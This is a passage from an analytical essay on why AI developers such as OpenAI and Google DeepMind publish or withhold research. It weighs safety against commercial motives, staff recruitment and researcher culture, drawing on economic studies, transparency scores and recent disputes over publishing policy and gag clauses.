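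If Sutskever was right about the past, OpenAI had also stopped publishing too late. By 2023 it had spent years telling its rivals how to build large language models. It is unclear how much difference this made. Much of this knowledge would probably have spread without OpenAI, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design that the GPT models use, and had large language models of their own. Bostrom's plan also assumes that early publishing does little harm of this kind.

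OpenAI did not withhold its safety findings to the same degree. With the report, it published a long account of GPT-4's risks, including what outside experts found when they tried to get dangerous help from the model and how OpenAI changed the model's behaviour in response. This is roughly what the Charter led readers to expect, that OpenAI would publish less about how to build the system and more about its dangers.

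### The return to open weights

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong reasoning model, Altman took a question on Reddit about releasing weights and publishing more research. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority.

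In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying that weights can't be taken back once they are released. To see what a malicious user could do, OpenAI had trained the larger model further on biology and hacking, trying to make it as dangerous as possible. It concluded that even this version stayed below the level it classed as high risk. OpenAI published the models' design and the results of these tests, but not the training data or code.

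OpenAI had therefore changed its policy on weights much more than its policy on publishing. A few weeks earlier, it had announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company would not explain how the model differed from its predecessors or what each solution had cost.

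The open models also weaken the safety case for some of OpenAI's earlier secrecy. gpt-oss-120b did better on common tests of reasoning than the original GPT-4, released in 2023. Once anyone could download gpt-oss-120b, danger could hardly explain why OpenAI still would not state GPT-4's size. The details might still have interested competitors or lawyers, or OpenAI may have seen no reason to go back and publish them.

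It is harder to say whether OpenAI has kept sharing its safety research. It runs a blog for its work on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the opening post, *Hello World*, the blog is for rough, small or quickly changing work that does not suit a full paper, including some that would not otherwise have appeared. This is a step towards sharing more, but it also confirms that some safety research had previously stayed inside the company, although for reasons that are common in universities too. OpenAI does not publish a list of its safety research, so nobody outside can work out what share of it is published, or whether the rest is unpublished for commercial reasons.

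### What the 2026 principles leave out

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which sets out five principles for OpenAI's work. Nothing in it concerns publishing research. It also omits the pledge to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

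Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two documents for Euronews and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. This may well be right, but OpenAI has not said so. Altman did not mention the Charter or say that the new principles replaced it. The new principles do not mention the pledge to stop and assist such a rival, but in June 2026 the full Charter, including the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website.

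Under the new wording, OpenAI commits to much less. A company can collaborate on a safety problem while continuing to compete, and Altman did not say what would trigger the periods he had in mind. The change also matters for publishing. OpenAI could hardly have assisted another project without explaining how its own systems worked, so the original pledge was in effect a promise to share research with one careful rival late in the race, when sharing it with everybody might be dangerous.

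Altman argued that because the future is unpredictable, OpenAI has to be ready to change its positions as it learns more, and he said it would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. That policy is reasonable, and the uncertainty is real. However, the document that contains this assurance drops the Charter's most definite pledge without giving a reason. OpenAI may now think the pledge unworkable, or it may have found the pledge unwelcome once it had strong rivals that might have qualified for help. Outsiders cannot tell which, and given its assurance of transparency, OpenAI should have told them.

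### 722 manuscripts from a model nobody else can use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model that the company had not released. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups, and many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

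Almost none of this helps anyone build a similar model. The model produced the manuscripts, whereas the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 explained how OpenAI had made those models. OpenAI still had not said how the model worked, so it would be wrong to conclude from the number of papers that it had reversed course on openness.

OpenAI asked for advice before publishing the results. Its 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the company was working with independent mathematicians on how to communicate such results. OpenAI followed part of their advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the advisers had asked for the prompts and how much computing the results took. OpenAI withheld the prompts and gave only an average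 for the computing, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that people should treat claims that a single AI agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

Safety could explain why OpenAI has not released the model. A system this good at mathematics might find ways to break encryption, and The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that the company restricted such work internally. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date. Safety is much less likely to explain why it has withheld the prompts and computing time for each pure mathematics problem whose solution is already public. But those details would show critics how much help the model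 needed and competitors what it costs to run.

Commercial advantage also helps to explain why OpenAI published so much. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes difficult mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. OpenAI says it put millions of dollars of computing power into the seven Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI could advertise its model by publishing results while keeping its methods secret.

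The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power. The association pointed out that OpenAI's own advisers had opened their first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The advisers feared a two-tier system in which the companies leave everyone else behind.

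Publication at least allowed people to find mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on a sound foundation. But the 1,147-page proof stayed private while five physicists reviewed it, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The reviewers wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the episode a publicity stunt and argued that a month of secrecy had let OpenAI's claims stand while nobody could challenge them.

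The reviewers released everything on 25 November. Their statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) described withholding the material as their own decision and defended it. They had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to support its claim, and that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. Neither they nor OpenAI's critics suggested that the proof was dangerous. The reviewers still favoured a short, fixed delay for checking, but decided not to withhold anything again until the physics profession had discussed the matter, because a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it".

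## How commercial incentives affect the promise

OpenAI had no language product when it withheld GPT-2, but it was selling access to its models by the time it withheld the methods behind GPT-4. Other developers also start selling access to their models as they grow. A developer's commercial interests can make it stop publishing long before or long after its research becomes dangerous, depending on its position in the market.

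### What a company gains and loses by publishing

A company that publishes its research pays for work that its rivals can read for free. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) summarises several reasons economists have proposed for why a company might do so anyway. Doing research gives a company what Cohen and Levinthal called absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. Research also attracts talented scientists and improves the company's standing with investors, customers and regulators. When a company publishes code, outsiders find faults in it and add to it, and some go on to buy whatever the company sells alongside it.

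Absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research, is a better reason for a company to do research than to publish it. The company could read others' papers without releasing its own, as long as others kept publishing. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies withholding research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas that helped the field grow.

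Arora and colleagues compared the value of research to the company that does it with the damage when rivals use it. In their model two firms compete, and only one of them does research. It chooses the amount of research, r, that maximises

Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r)·d₀ − γr

Here d₀ is the firm's own innovation, d₁ is its rival's, and Π is what the firm earns in the market given both. The firm's cost per unit of innovation is φ(r), which falls as it does more research, and γ is the price of a unit of research. Some of the research leaks to the rival and lowers its costs, so the rival usually innovates more and Π falls. The firm therefore adds research until the saving on its own innovation from another unit equals the price of that unit plus the profit lost to the rival.

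Arora and colleagues tested this on about 800,000 scientific publications by American companies between 1980 and 2015. They counted citations to a company's papers in its own patents as internal use and citations in rivals' patents as leaks, giving more weight to closer competitors. Companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it, and their stock market value followed the same pattern. By one estimate, about 0.64 of an extra internal citation offset one extra citation by a rival. The researchers do not claim to have proved cause and effect, but the pattern persisted when they used differences in tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting that were unrelated to the company's own research.

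Discoveries made at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in the 1970s often benefited other companies, such as Apple and Microsoft. Xerox still recovered its investment for a time, because the laboratory also invented the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business. Google was in a similar position with the transformer, which it used throughout its own products while OpenAI also built on it.

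Arora and colleagues treat corporate research as something that normally comes out in scientific papers, so a company that wants the benefit has to accept that rivals will learn from it too. An AI developer, by contrast, can use a new training method in its own models without telling anyone. The method's usefulness is then a reason to do the research, but not to publish it. The remaining reasons to publish are side benefits, such as recruits, outside contributions and a good reputation, and these have to outweigh whatever rivals gain from the paper.

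### How sales can close a laboratory early

Selling access to a model makes it harder for a developer to keep publishing its methods, because its customers can leave for a rival. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used capability index, at 60% of the price. It also estimates that open models reach a given level of capability about four months after closed ones. When products are this similar, a published method that improves a rival's model by a few points can cost its inventor a lot of revenue.

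In the earlier worked example, a developer that loses little from leaks (k = 0.5) stops publishing at c = 12, eight years late. Suppose instead that k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 a year as sales grow. By c = 3, k has reached 2 and the loss to rivals, kc, equals the yearly gain of 6. The developer then stops publishing a year before the trigger without anyone enforcing the promise, and it may not have thought about the promise at all.

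Outsiders should be fairly pleased in this example, because they lose a net benefit of 1 when the developer closes a year early, whereas they would have lost 28 if it had closed at c = 12. But the example puts all research on a single scale, on which the most advanced results are both the most dangerous and the most valuable, and real results vary more than that. A cheaper way to train a model that answers customers' questions may be very profitable and endanger nobody. A demonstration that a simple trick removes a model's safeguards may be dangerous and worth nothing to a competitor. Commercial pressure makes a developer withhold the training method but gives it little reason to withhold the demonstration.

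Charging for access does not immediately stop a developer from publishing. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 and still described the model in detail, probably because it had little revenue to lose yet. The pressure to withhold research grows with the business, so a developer that still publishes after its first sales may just be smaller than one that has stopped, rather than more committed to openness.

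### Why a challenger stays open

A company that is behind has few customers to lose, and openness is one of the cheapest ways to get noticed. If it gives a model away, people build products on the model, learn its tools and write about it. The free model also takes business from the leader. In the worked example, a challenger with k = 0.5 that gains 8 a year from openness, instead of 6, would continue publishing until c = 16. Such a company has a strong incentive to decide that its trigger has not been reached.

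VentureBeat's September 2026 comparison of open-weight systems still included a DeepSeek model, more than a year after the company's reasoning model R1 made it famous. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so giving Llama away did not undercut its main product. But its policy has been less steady than DeepSeek's. Meta replaced Llama with a new line of models called Muse in April 2026, then released one of them, Muse Glimmer, with open weights in August. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, was probably referring to this release when he wrote that a major American laboratory had "returned to open weights" that summer.

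Both companies have released weights much more freely than information about how they made them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A challenger can win users by releasing a finished model while keeping its data and methods secret, so commercial pressure may delay the end of open weights much longer than the end of publishing. This should not reassure anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, because a person who has the weights can use the model without knowing how it was made.

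### Google DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had built its reputation on published science, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some generative AI papers that managers considered strategic now had to wait six months. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

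DeepMind reportedly stopped some papers from being published, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the company also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (Financial Times, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

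Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. That is compatible with everything the scientists described, since a laboratory can publish a great deal while withholding the papers that matter most to competitors. The company closed part of its research for commercial reasons, without any safety trigger, and did not defend the rules as a safety measure.

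The length of the embargo fits a commercial explanation. If open-weight developers are about four months behind, a method kept secret for six months has already given its inventor most of its competitive advantage. A dangerous method would rarely become safe to publish in that time. A delay of a few months can help when a paper describes a security flaw that needs to be fixed, but that would be a reason to delay papers about flaws, not papers of strategic value.

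A six-month delay is a mild restriction, because everyone can eventually read the paper. The blocked papers are a greater loss. If a company's researchers find that its model is worse than a competitor's at some task, customers and outside scientists would want to know, and the finding would help almost nobody do harm.

The stricter publication rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of technical employees, found that DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the rules. But the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned large offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the year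 to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Neither company is known for revealing its methods, so a wish to publish can't have been the main reason for many of these moves.

### What companies disclose about their models

Outsiders know about DeepMind's blocked papers only because employees talked to a newspaper. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a more systematic view. Researchers at Stanford and other universities list 100 things a developer could disclose about its most important model and give a point for each one it does disclose. Because the list is the same for every developer, readers can see what a company has left out.

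*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies and found an average of 41 out of 100. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

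| Subject | Items | Average score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model (data, computing power, methods, code) | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model itself (design, abilities, risks, release) | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use after release (policies, monitoring, effects) | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier and 37 in 2023. Much of the fall since 2024 may be due to changes in the scoring, because Wan and colleagues made the criteria stricter and kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

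Companies are least open about how they build their models, which is what competitors would most like to know. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for openness about this. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers are silent about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about computing power because they regard it as a competitive advantage. Safety could also explain part of the silence, at least about training methods.

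Developers that release their models' weights are not always transparent in other ways. On average, the five developers with open weights scored higher than the eight without, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta was also in the bottom half. The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may want to know where the training data came from before they rely on a model, so disclosure helps these companies sell. IBM earned every point on the subject, but it was not competing to build the most capable model and might have disclosed less if it had been.

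The Index covers facts about one model per company and does not count research papers. A laboratory could publish excellent science and still score badly, so the scores are only indirect evidence about publishing.

### Telling safety from advantage

Fear of misuse and fear of competition can both lead a developer to publish less, so outsiders can learn about its motive only from results that one fear would lead it to withhold and the other would not.

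| Kind of result | A developer concerned only with safety | A developer concerned only with advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and useful to rivals | Withholds | Withholds |
| Dangerous but of no use to rivals | Withholds | Has no reason to withhold |
| Harmless but useful to rivals | Publishes | Withholds |
| Harmless and of no use to rivals | Publishes | Has no reason to withhold |

Most arguments about secrecy, including the one about GPT-4's training method, are hard to settle because they concern the top row. GPT-2 belonged in the second row, at least as OpenAI saw it in 2019. DeepMind's unflattering comparisons belong in the third row if "useful to rivals" includes useful in rivals' advertising.

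The Index contains another case of the third kind. Developers advertise their models with test scores, but a score means little if the training data included the test questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Some developers may not have measured the overlap, which takes work, but safety is not a plausible reason for failing to disclose it, because the information would not help anyone build a weapon.

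Safety findings are a more demanding test. A developer that closes for safety should keep publishing what it learns about dangers and safeguards, except for details that would help an attacker. It should include findings that embarrass it, since publishing only flattering ones is advertising. Most companies report some evaluation of their models' risks, but according to Wan and colleagues, none released enough for outsiders to reproduce its tests of the safeguards built into its model. A company may have a safety reason to withhold the prompts used in these tests, since they may include successful attacks. But it could give them to an independent laboratory in confidence, and refusing to do even that would be harder to excuse.

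When a developer starts and stops withholding information can also suggest its motive. A developer concerned about danger would probably start when tests find a dangerous ability, and stop when defences improve or the knowledge is public anyway. One protecting a commercial advantage is more likely to start with a product launch and stop when competitors catch up. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's size, which continued after it gave away a better model, fits neither pattern well.

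These tests are hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know what a developer has decided not to publish. Outsiders could apply them more reliably if developers kept a list of withheld results, with the reason for each, and let an independent reviewer read it. Without a record like this, outsiders depend on leaks, which may come from employees whose papers the company rejected.

Even if commercial and safety motives both keep dangerous research secret for now, a developer's motive matters because commercial positions change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model overtook Google's at the top of a leading index in November 2026. The lead had already changed hands earlier that year. A leader that keeps its methods secret to protect its sales may find, after two bad years, that it would gain more by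 publishing them. By then the methods will probably be more dangerous than they were when it stopped publishing, and if it never had a safety reason for withholding them, its past conduct gives no reason to expect it to hesitate.

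## How recruiting and researcher culture affect the promise

A developer's researchers have their own reasons to publish, because papers show other employers what they can do. If a researcher spends five years on secret work, a university or rival company will find it hard to check how good she is at it. A ban on publishing therefore makes a job less attractive to her, and an employer that imposes one has to offer her something else or hire people who care less about publishing.

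Openness helps a developer attract researchers, which is why Sutskever wanted OpenAI to keep sharing for the time being. But if the developer plans to stop publishing later, the researchers it attracts this way are also the ones most likely to object when it does.

### What permission to publish is worth

Economists have tried to measure how much pay scientists will give up in order to publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists can hide this trade-off, because the best ones may get both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and comparing the offers made to each person. Offers that gave a biologist more scope to take part in open science came with lower pay. This was still true when Stern left out the offers from universities,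 so low university pay alone did not explain it. The pattern did depend on comparing offers made to the same person.

A gap between salary offers shows what the market pays, but a particular scientist may demand far more. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Students who rated their own ability highly, and those from leading institutions, wanted more money to stop publishing. They also wanted higher salaries when they could publish, so letting researchers publish doesn't make the best people cheap to hire.

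These differences also affect who applies. In *A taste for science*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 doctoral students and found that those who preferred industry cared less about publishing and recognition from other scientists, and more about salary and access to resources. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The survey suggests that a secretive company can hire such people without paying much extra, but will probably have a less able staff.

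A developer that publishes and later stops may therefore have to pay its researchers more than one that never published. Suppose ten equally able researchers would give up publishing for extra pay of 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars a year. A company that is secret from the start can fill three posts at no extra pay by hiring the three who don't mind. A company that advertises its openness may attract the three who care most. If it later closes, it will have to pay those three a total of $180,000 more a year or lose some of them. Salaries at companies that were always secret will not show this cost, because those companies never hired the people who mind.

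None of these studies was about AI researchers, and the surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, so the studies are weak evidence of what an AI developer would have to pay today. They are still good evidence that scientists differ widely in how much they care about publishing.

### What AI researchers expect

In the autumn of 2019, a few months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Of the 3,030 people they wrote to, 524 answered at least some questions. Each respondent saw three of seven items, such as code or training data, and rated how openly researchers should share them, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

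Of the respondents, 84% said researchers should be required to share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most wanted researchers to share code, training data and models, but thought this should be encouraged rather than required. Several developers have since done nearly the opposite, releasing their models' weights but few details of how they made them.

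Most of the respondents also accepted some caution, with 20% strongly agreeing and 39% somewhat agreeing that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications before publishing. This is compatible with their support for openness, since a discussion need not end in a refusal to publish. It is therefore a weaker justification than it might seem for a developer to withhold whole areas of research.

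Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and company researchers in what they thought should be shared. But everyone in the sample had published at a major conference, so the survey left out company researchers who never publish, who probably mind secrecy least. University researchers were also more likely to reply. The survey predates the commercial success of language models, so it better describes the culture developers recruited from when they made their early promises than the one they recruit from now.

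Apple used to keep its AI research secret. Researchers blamed this for the company's falling behind Google and Amazon in digital assistants, because staff who could not publish found it harder to benefit from advances elsewhere. In December 2016, Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at a conference in Barcelona that the company would start publishing. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes" (Slashdot, *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning*, 2016). He said the aim was to attract and keep talented researchers (SiliconANGLE, *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research*, 2016).

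Apple's first paper appeared within three weeks. Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, notes that its writers had submitted it for review on 15 November, before the announcement, so Apple had already begun to relax the rule. The paper was about training systems on simulated images and revealed little about Apple's products. In *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016), Engadget asked the company whether the new policy would cover many of its findings or only those it thought safe to disclose. The slide did not specify this, and a recruit who relied on it would have struggled to show later that Apple had broken its word.

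If a company as rich and secretive as Apple changed its publishing policy to attract researchers, money alone was probably not enough to recruit them in 2016. But Apple was competing with companies such as Google, where researchers could earn a large salary and still publish.

### Two promises that fall due together

A developer may tell recruits that they can publish and tell the public that it will stop publishing when its systems become dangerous. Once that happens, it cannot keep both promises. OpenAI set no limit on publishing in its founding statement, and its Charter, which said it expected to publish less, came more than two years later. Someone who joined in between could reasonably have expected to keep publishing for a long time.

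The promise to recruits that they can publish is also time-inconsistent, because the developer has much of the benefit once they have joined. But if the developer breaks that promise, the researchers can resign the same week, and the best of them will have other offers. If it continues to publish dangerous work, members of the public have to notice the danger, agree on it, and then find a way to make the developer care. A manager who has to disappoint one of the two groups will therefore feel pressure from the staff much sooner.

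Researchers' reasons for publishing affect how they will respond if a developer stops. Sauermann and Roach distinguish scientists who publish to improve their careers from those who value openness itself. Someone in the first group may accept lower pay while she builds a reputation, then ask for more money or leave. She may not mind much if the developer stops publishing after she has become well known, but a junior colleague with no papers yet would lose a lot. Someone in the second group is harder to compensate, because secrecy defeats her purpose in taking the job.

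A confidentiality agreement can forbid departing researchers to copy documents or reveal secrets, but they will still remember which approaches failed, and this can save a new employer months of work. How much harm this does depends on why the developer stopped publishing. If the worry was misuse by small groups, stopping publication is still useful even when some staff leave, because a researcher who changes jobs informs one employer, while a published paper reaches everybody, including criminals. If the worry was a race, it is much less useful, because the new employer is likely to be one of the rivals the developer wanted to hold back.

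A developer could reduce the conflict by telling recruits about the trigger before they join. Altman's 2015 plan for employment contracts to mention the board's power over dangerous releases would have done something like this. Some candidates would have gone elsewhere, but those who accepted would have known what they were agreeing to, and the developer would have had less reason to fear mass resignations when it stopped publishing. However, disclosure gives up part of the recruiting advantage that made early openness attractive. A developer that leaves the trigger vague gets more of that advantage at first but faces more conflict later, as with the promise to the public.

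### What can replace publication

Developers can offer researchers other things in place of a public record, most simply pay, and the amounts have become very large. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive told employees that Altman was exaggerating, but several OpenAI researchers did move to Meta that summer. For most people, even a tenth of that amount would be worth more than publishing several more papers.

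This competition shows that developers can afford to compensate these few researchers for not publishing. The departures from Google DeepMind to other secretive laboratories also suggest this. But the competition does not prove that money replaces publication, because companies would probably pay the same people as much if everybody published.

Unlike salary, shares in the company lose value when rivals copy its methods, so a researcher who owns a lot of them has her own reason to want secrecy. Shares that she receives over several years also give her a reason to stay after the developer stops publishing. But owning shares makes her less useful as a check on the company's motives, because she gains from commercial secrecy whether or not it makes anyone safer, and she would lose money if the developer gave up revenue for safety.

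Access to computing power may matter even more to people who want to work on the largest systems. Companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the most capable models are also the least transparent. A researcher can still publish freely at a university but will find it hard to study how to build such a model there. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish open research instead of joining the big companies. His campaign suggests that the wish to publish is not keeping enough academics away from those companies.

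Recognition inside the company can replace some of the praise that a paper would bring. In a laboratory with hundreds of specialists, colleagues may understand a result better than most readers of a journal would. Outside employers cannot see this recognition directly, but they may hear about it from former colleagues, because people often move between the same few companies. Delaying a paper rather than withholding it preserves more of a researcher's public record. Under DeepMind's six-month embargo, a researcher eventually publishes her paper, but another laboratory may publish the same idea first and take the credit.

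Developers can also publish in a form that does them less harm. In July 2026, *Science* reported on a study of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, in an article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. The researchers counted 2,077 papers and preprints with someone from one of the companies as first or last author, positions that usually indicate a leading role. More than half of the companies had none, and all 317 together accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

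OpenAI was able to recruit thousands of people, although very few of them built a substantial publication record there. But many of the 4,500 people counted do not do research, and the study of their publications left out technical reports and blog posts, which is how AI companies now announce much of their work. Being one of many contributors to a famous technical report may help a career more than leading a conference paper. The study also doesn't compare OpenAI's earlier and later years, so it can't show how much the company's publishing has declined. It omits Google and Meta because they are not private start-ups.

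If researchers come to care less about publishing, developers will close sooner. In the earlier worked example, a developer gains 6 a year from publishing and closes at c = 6/k, where c is its systems' capability and k measures how much leaks to rivals hurt it. Suppose 4 of the 6 is money saved on pay, because researchers would want compensation for working in secret. If they stop asking for it, the developer's gain from publishing falls to 2. A developer with k = 0.5 then closes at c = 4, as it promised, instead of eight years late. One with k = 1.5, which used to close on time, closes at about c = 1.3, nearly three years early.

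The decline of the old publishing culture thus makes developers less likely to publish dangerous research and more likely to withhold harmless research. Outsiders can also no longer rely on staff to demand a justification when a company wants to keep harmless work secret for profit, as they could when researchers insisted on publishing.

### Staff who press for restraint

Some researchers want their employer to be more cautious than its managers do. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents who knew more about AI safety, or who thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to support review before publication. A developer that hires such people builds internal support for ending publication. Its promise to stop publishing may help it recruit them, in which case it would lose staff by breaking the promise. These researchers counter the pressure from colleagues who joined to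 publish, and the balance between the two groups depends partly on whom the developer hires.

Employees are also well placed to notice a breach. Anyone can see that a developer has published a paper, but outsiders may not know that the company's tests had found the method dangerous. They know even less about papers the company held back, unless staff speak to a newspaper, as DeepMind's did.

Staff have sometimes forced a company to change its plans. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Over half of the researchers in the 2019 survey supported that decision, and 9% opposed it. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on weapons that kill without human control, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to,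 and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

Giving these answers required no sacrifice, and opposition to publishing a risky paper is likely to be much weaker than opposition to machines that kill. The victory over Maven did not last. Google has since lifted its restrictions on military AI and signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Employees can stop a particular contract while they are angry about it, but to hold a company to a policy for eight years, they have to stay interested and employed there, while the managers need only wait. When the most worried people resign in protest, the staff who remain are less likely to object the next time.

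Researchers were still willing to organise in 2026. Clubic describes two joint letters from that year. In March, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in July, more than 1,200 people at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic asked for a collective slowdown in AI development. Staff who ask for a slowdown would probably support a decision to stop publishing dangerous methods. But staff do not always use their power in favour of caution. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had dismissed.

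### The contracts at Google DeepMind

Employees can report a broken promise only if they are free to speak. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind staff in London were protesting against a non-disparagement clause in their contracts, which barred them for life from criticising the company. The newspaper had read one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees. Such a clause goes further than a duty to protect trade secrets, because it can cover opinions based entirely on public information.

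IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* traces the dispute to two resignations over Google's military work. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left the company, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He complained that it made no exception for legally protected disclosures and said he had raised this formally in September without result. Current employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording.

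On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts. Google also said that staff could raise concerns through internal channels and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*). It did not say that it would change existing contracts, which is what the protesting employees wanted.

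Their caution makes sense, because Google's assurance is a promise that may be hard to keep. It was easy to give during bad publicity. Google would be most tempted to break it if a former researcher said something that seriously damaged the company, perhaps years later and under different managers. Removing the clause from existing contracts would take the decision away from those managers. As long as the clause remains, a researcher considering speaking out has to guess what those managers will do.

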